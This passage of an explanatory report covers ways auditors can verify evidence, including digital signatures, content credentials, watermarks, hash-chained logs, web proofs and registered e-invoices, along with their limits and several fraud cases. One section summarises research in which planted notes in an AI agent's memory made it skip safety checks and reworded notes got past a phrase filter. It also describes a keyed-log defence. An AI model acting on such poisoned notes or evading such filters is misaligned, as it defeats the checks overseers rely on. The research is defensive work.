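Credentials can also expire. A signed image from a pilot program run by Arizona's Secretary of State passed verification in January 2025 but failed a year later, although the file had not changed. An auditor should therefore check a file's credentials when it arrives and record the result.

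Golaszewski and colleagues conclude that nobody should yet rely on C2PA for financial disclosures. The January 2026 specification includes some of their suggestions, but the April version addressed none of their remaining concerns. Young and colleagues are more optimistic, partly because the coalition now grades signing certificates by how secure the signing device is. Microsoft helped found the coalition, so it has an interest in the method's success. Both groups agree that valid credentials do not prove the content is true.

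### Watermarks

A watermark is a faint pattern in the image itself. In Chen, Wang and colleagues' *VeriOrigin* (2026), the issuer's software adds one by slightly changing pixels across the page before sending it. Editing part of the page later disrupts the pattern there, and a detector marks that area as altered.

In November 2026 the researchers reported testing VeriOrigin and two competing watermarks on 100 pages from AIForge-Doc, the collection of AI-edited receipts and forms. The F1 score here measures how well the area marked as altered overlaps with the area that had really changed, and a perfect match scores 1. VeriOrigin scored 0.955, and the better of the two competitors scored 0.812. VeriOrigin's score is impressive because half of the altered fields covered less than about 0.8 per cent of the page.

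However, the score fell to 0.319 when the researchers saved the pages as JPEG images at quality 90, which is fairly light compression. The watermark also carries a code that identifies the source, and 98.5 per cent of that code remained readable after the same compression. An auditor could therefore find the issuer's genuine mark on a page, miss the altered amount and conclude that the page was intact.

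A watermark helps only if the issuer applied it before the forger got the document. In the test, the researchers marked each genuine page first and then inserted the forged field. If a supplier doesn't watermark its invoices, the detector has no pattern to look for. The auditor can't solve this by marking files on arrival, because the watermark would also cover any forgery already in them. Forensic detectors such as TruFor are less accurate but work on documents the issuer never marked.

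An issuer willing to watermark its documents could also sign them. A digital signature is the better choice for an original file because it exposes a change to even one character. Watermarks are more useful when people share documents as photographs or scans, but those are often compressed, which can damage the watermark.

### Logs built from chained hashes

A signature protects a finished document, but much compliance evidence is a log that grows every day. In a tamper-evident log, each entry contains the hash of the entry before it. Suppose entry 500 records that an administrator removed a user's access on 3 July. If someone later changes the date to 30 June, the entry's hash will no longer match the one stored in entry 501.

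The company that runs the log could hide the change by recalculating every later hash, which might take a computer a few seconds. To prevent this, someone outside the company has to hold a recent hash. If the company sends its auditor the latest hash every night, a change to any earlier entry will produce a chain that doesn't match the auditor's copy, even if that one short code covers millions of entries.

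Amazon's cloud service can produce hourly signed summaries of a customer's activity logs, each linked to the one before by a hash. Blockchains apply the same idea to a log that many parties hold. *When Enforcement Goes Digital* (Waseem, 2025) reports that the tax authorities of Shenzhen and Beijing are testing blockchains for invoices, but notes that a blockchain cannot guarantee the original entry was true. Neither method reveals events that the company never logged.

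### Checking what an AI agent did

AI agents often keep notes on their progress because the model has no memory of earlier steps. An AI auditor might read in its notes that it has already checked a bank's address against the supervisor's register. If that note is false, the auditor may send its confirmation request to a forger.

In *Proof-of-Execution Memory* (August 2026), Rahman and Kim found that planted notes claiming a safety check was complete often led agents to skip it, and that rewording the notes defeated a filter for suspicious phrases. Their defence ignores the wording. Instead, the software that runs each safety check adds an entry to a chained log. Each entry's hash is computed with a secret key, so someone who can edit the log still cannot create a valid entry without the key.

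If the agent proposes to skip a check, an ordinary program looks for an entry showing that the check ran for that particular item. If there is no such entry, or if the chain is broken, the program runs the check. In the example above, an entry for another bank's address would not count.

The researchers tested the defence with three models on tasks such as adding a medical record and completing a purchase. No attack succeeded, and the defence never blocked a skip that the log supported. With 1,000 entries in the log, each lookup took about 1.5 milliseconds. The models are old, but that matters less than usual because the defence does not depend on a model's judgement.

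Digital signatures on the notes gave no protection in the same tests, because the attacker controlled a component with permission to write notes, so the false notes carried valid signatures.

The defence protects only the decisions that its designers connect to the log. An old entry can also justify skipping a check after the facts have changed, unless entries expire. Anyone who obtains the key can forge entries.

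A person reviewing an AI auditor's work can use such a log to see whether the agent sent a confirmation request, to which address, and whether a reply arrived. An auditor can check the audited company's agents the same way, but a company that controls both the agent and the log's key can invent entries, so the auditor needs a log that another party controls. Even a genuine log of an access review shows only that the agent opened the accounts, not that it compared them with the staff list.

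### Proof that data came from a bank's website

An auditor without direct access to a company's bank records may receive a page that the company downloaded from its bank's website. The company's browser verified the bank's server when it connected, but the saved page doesn't prove to the auditor that it came from the bank. The browser and the server share the secret keys that protect the data during the session, so the company could write a false page afterwards and use those keys to make it look as if the bank had sent it.

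*VET Your Agent* (2025) describes a web proof, which adds a notary to the connection. The company's computer and the notary jointly connect to the bank's server, and neither can complete the session alone. Only the company can read the page. At the end, the notary signs a commitment, a short code that fixes the contents without revealing them. The company can then show the auditor the balance and keep the rest private. The auditor checks the balance against the signed commitment and confirms which server sent it.

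*Binding Agent ID* (2025) adds a proof that an AI agent's program used the data in its calculation. This could help if the company's agent both downloads the balance and prepares the reconciliation.

Blockchain projects have done much of the work so far. Chainlink, which supplies outside data to blockchains, offers two such systems as part of a product, according to the survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026). One of them, Town Crier, replaces the notary with secure hardware that fetches the page and certifies the result.

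If the notary colludes with the company, the two can fake a session, so the audit firm might act as notary itself. A web proof would then address the concern that the company's login might lead to an imitation site or an altered page. It would not show whether the company has other accounts, because the company still chooses which page to open and which part to reveal.

### Invoices registered with a tax authority

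Many countries now require businesses to report individual invoices electronically. Waseem counts more than 40 countries that have introduced e-invoicing or plan to. The main purpose of e-invoicing is to let the tax authority automatically compare what the seller and the buyer report. In Greece, a business can send each invoice to an e-invoicing provider. According to *Blockchain-Enabled Secure Logging for Fiscal Electronic Mechanisms* (2026), the provider authenticates the invoice with a hash and forwards it to the tax authority's database, myDATA, and to the customer if they can receive it electronically.

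The copy held outside the company is useful to an auditor because the company can't easily backdate a registered invoice or change its amount after the year end. Registration also makes invented sales expensive, since a company that registers €10 million of false domestic sales in a country with 20 per cent value-added tax (VAT) owes €2 million in tax. The supposed customers may also see invoices they don't recognise.

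This protection is much weaker for exports, which usually carry no VAT and go to customers outside the national system. It would therefore have done little to expose invented foreign customers.

### When an authentic record is false

A valid digital signature ties a statement to a key but does not certify that the statement is true, as *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking* (2026) explains for C2PA, a content provenance standard. If Citadelle, Wirecard's supposed trustee, had digitally signed its false letters, the signatures would have been valid even though the money did not exist.

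| Method | What a successful check shows | How it can still mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Digital signature | Someone with the issuer's key signed this exact file | The issuer lies, or a thief uses the key |
| Content credentials | The signer attached this history to the file | The photograph shows a staged scene |
| Chained log | Nobody has changed an entry since an outsider received a later hash | The original entry was false or missing |
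| Registered invoice | Someone using the seller's account reported the sale | The sale never happened |
| Web proof | The named server sent this data | The company shows only a favourable part |

Someone with a stolen key or password can issue forgeries in an honest issuer's name. Police in India are investigating a case in which someone allegedly broke into a trader's tax account and uploaded 989 fake invoices worth more than 80 million rupees, according to Free Press Journal's *Bhopal Trader's GST Account Hacked, 989 Fake Invoices Worth ₹8 Crore*. The invoices would have appeared in the tax system under the trader's name. An issuer can revoke a stolen key, but only after it notices the theft, and the auditor's software has to check for the revocation.

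A company can also mislead an auditor with true records alone. If it has three bank accounts and one is badly overdrawn, it can provide signed statements for the other two, and both will pass verification.

Many honest organisations still send unsigned PDFs, so an AI auditor that rejected every unsigned file would be unusable. The auditor can treat a missing signature as suspicious only if it knows the issuer normally signs. A dishonest company can get around this check by forging documents from issuers that don't sign.

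### Does registration reduce fraud or move it?

The case for wide adoption of signed records is strongest for simple forgeries. The title policies in the Cantor case, Peregrine's bank statements and AOG's aircraft certificates all named a real issuer that had not produced them. If those issuers had signed every document and the recipients had insisted on signed originals, the forger would have needed a stolen key or an accomplice at the issuer, rather than just the ability to edit a file.

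Some evidence from countries with electronic invoicing suggests that checkable records change behaviour. In Peru, firms reported over 5 per cent more sales and purchases in the first year of e-invoicing, according to research that Waseem reviews. Economists who compared Italy's import records with its trading partners' export records estimated that mandatory e-invoicing cut Italy's VAT losses by €2.2 billion to €2.6 billion in 2019. In Rwanda, e-invoicing had a modest effect by itself but a much larger one when combined with tax audits.

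These results concern tax, where sellers usually want to report too little income, while a company deceiving its investors wants to report too much. The studies show that businesses respond when someone else can compare their records, but they don't show how much registration would reduce fraud in company accounts.

The argument against these checks is that fraudsters switch to records that pass them. Waseem explains that automatic matching catches a sale that only one side reports, but not a false invoice that both sides have agreed on. Two recent Romanian cases fit this pattern, although both are allegations by the tax authority. In June 2026 it accused a construction company of using the e-invoicing system to issue invoices in the names of shell companies, as Crăciun reported in *Control ANAF la o firmă de construcții* (2026). The company had declared 27 million lei of purchases from them,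 and the authority put the lost revenue at 8.7 million lei, or about €1.7 million. In October it said that five recruitment firms had recorded more than 32 million lei of invoices for services that nobody could prove were provided. According to Digi24's *Firme care aduc muncitori din Asia, prinse într-un mecanism cu facturi fictive* (2026), inspectors believe that registration made the invoices look legal.

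The cases show that fraud continues despite registration, but total fraud may still have fallen, since nobody knows how much the Romanian system deterred. The new methods also take more effort, because a fraudster needs shell companies, cooperative partners or stolen accounts. Waseem notes that honest firms also bear costs. In Pakistan, the smallest firms spent more on preparing and filing VAT returns than they paid in VAT, and most of that cost came from reporting each transaction.

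Matching also raises false alarms. In Uganda, buyers and sellers reported different amounts in 79 per cent of the monthly comparisons between pairs of firms, often because of mistakes. An AI auditor that treated every mismatch as a sign of fraud would flag most of these comparisons, including many where someone had simply made a mistake.

In the October case, the Romanian inspectors checked more than the register. They found that nobody had paid the invoices, that some issuers were inactive or insolvent, and that some of their official managers couldn't describe the business. An AI auditor with access to bank records and the company register could make the first two checks for every supplier, but a person would probably have to interview the managers.
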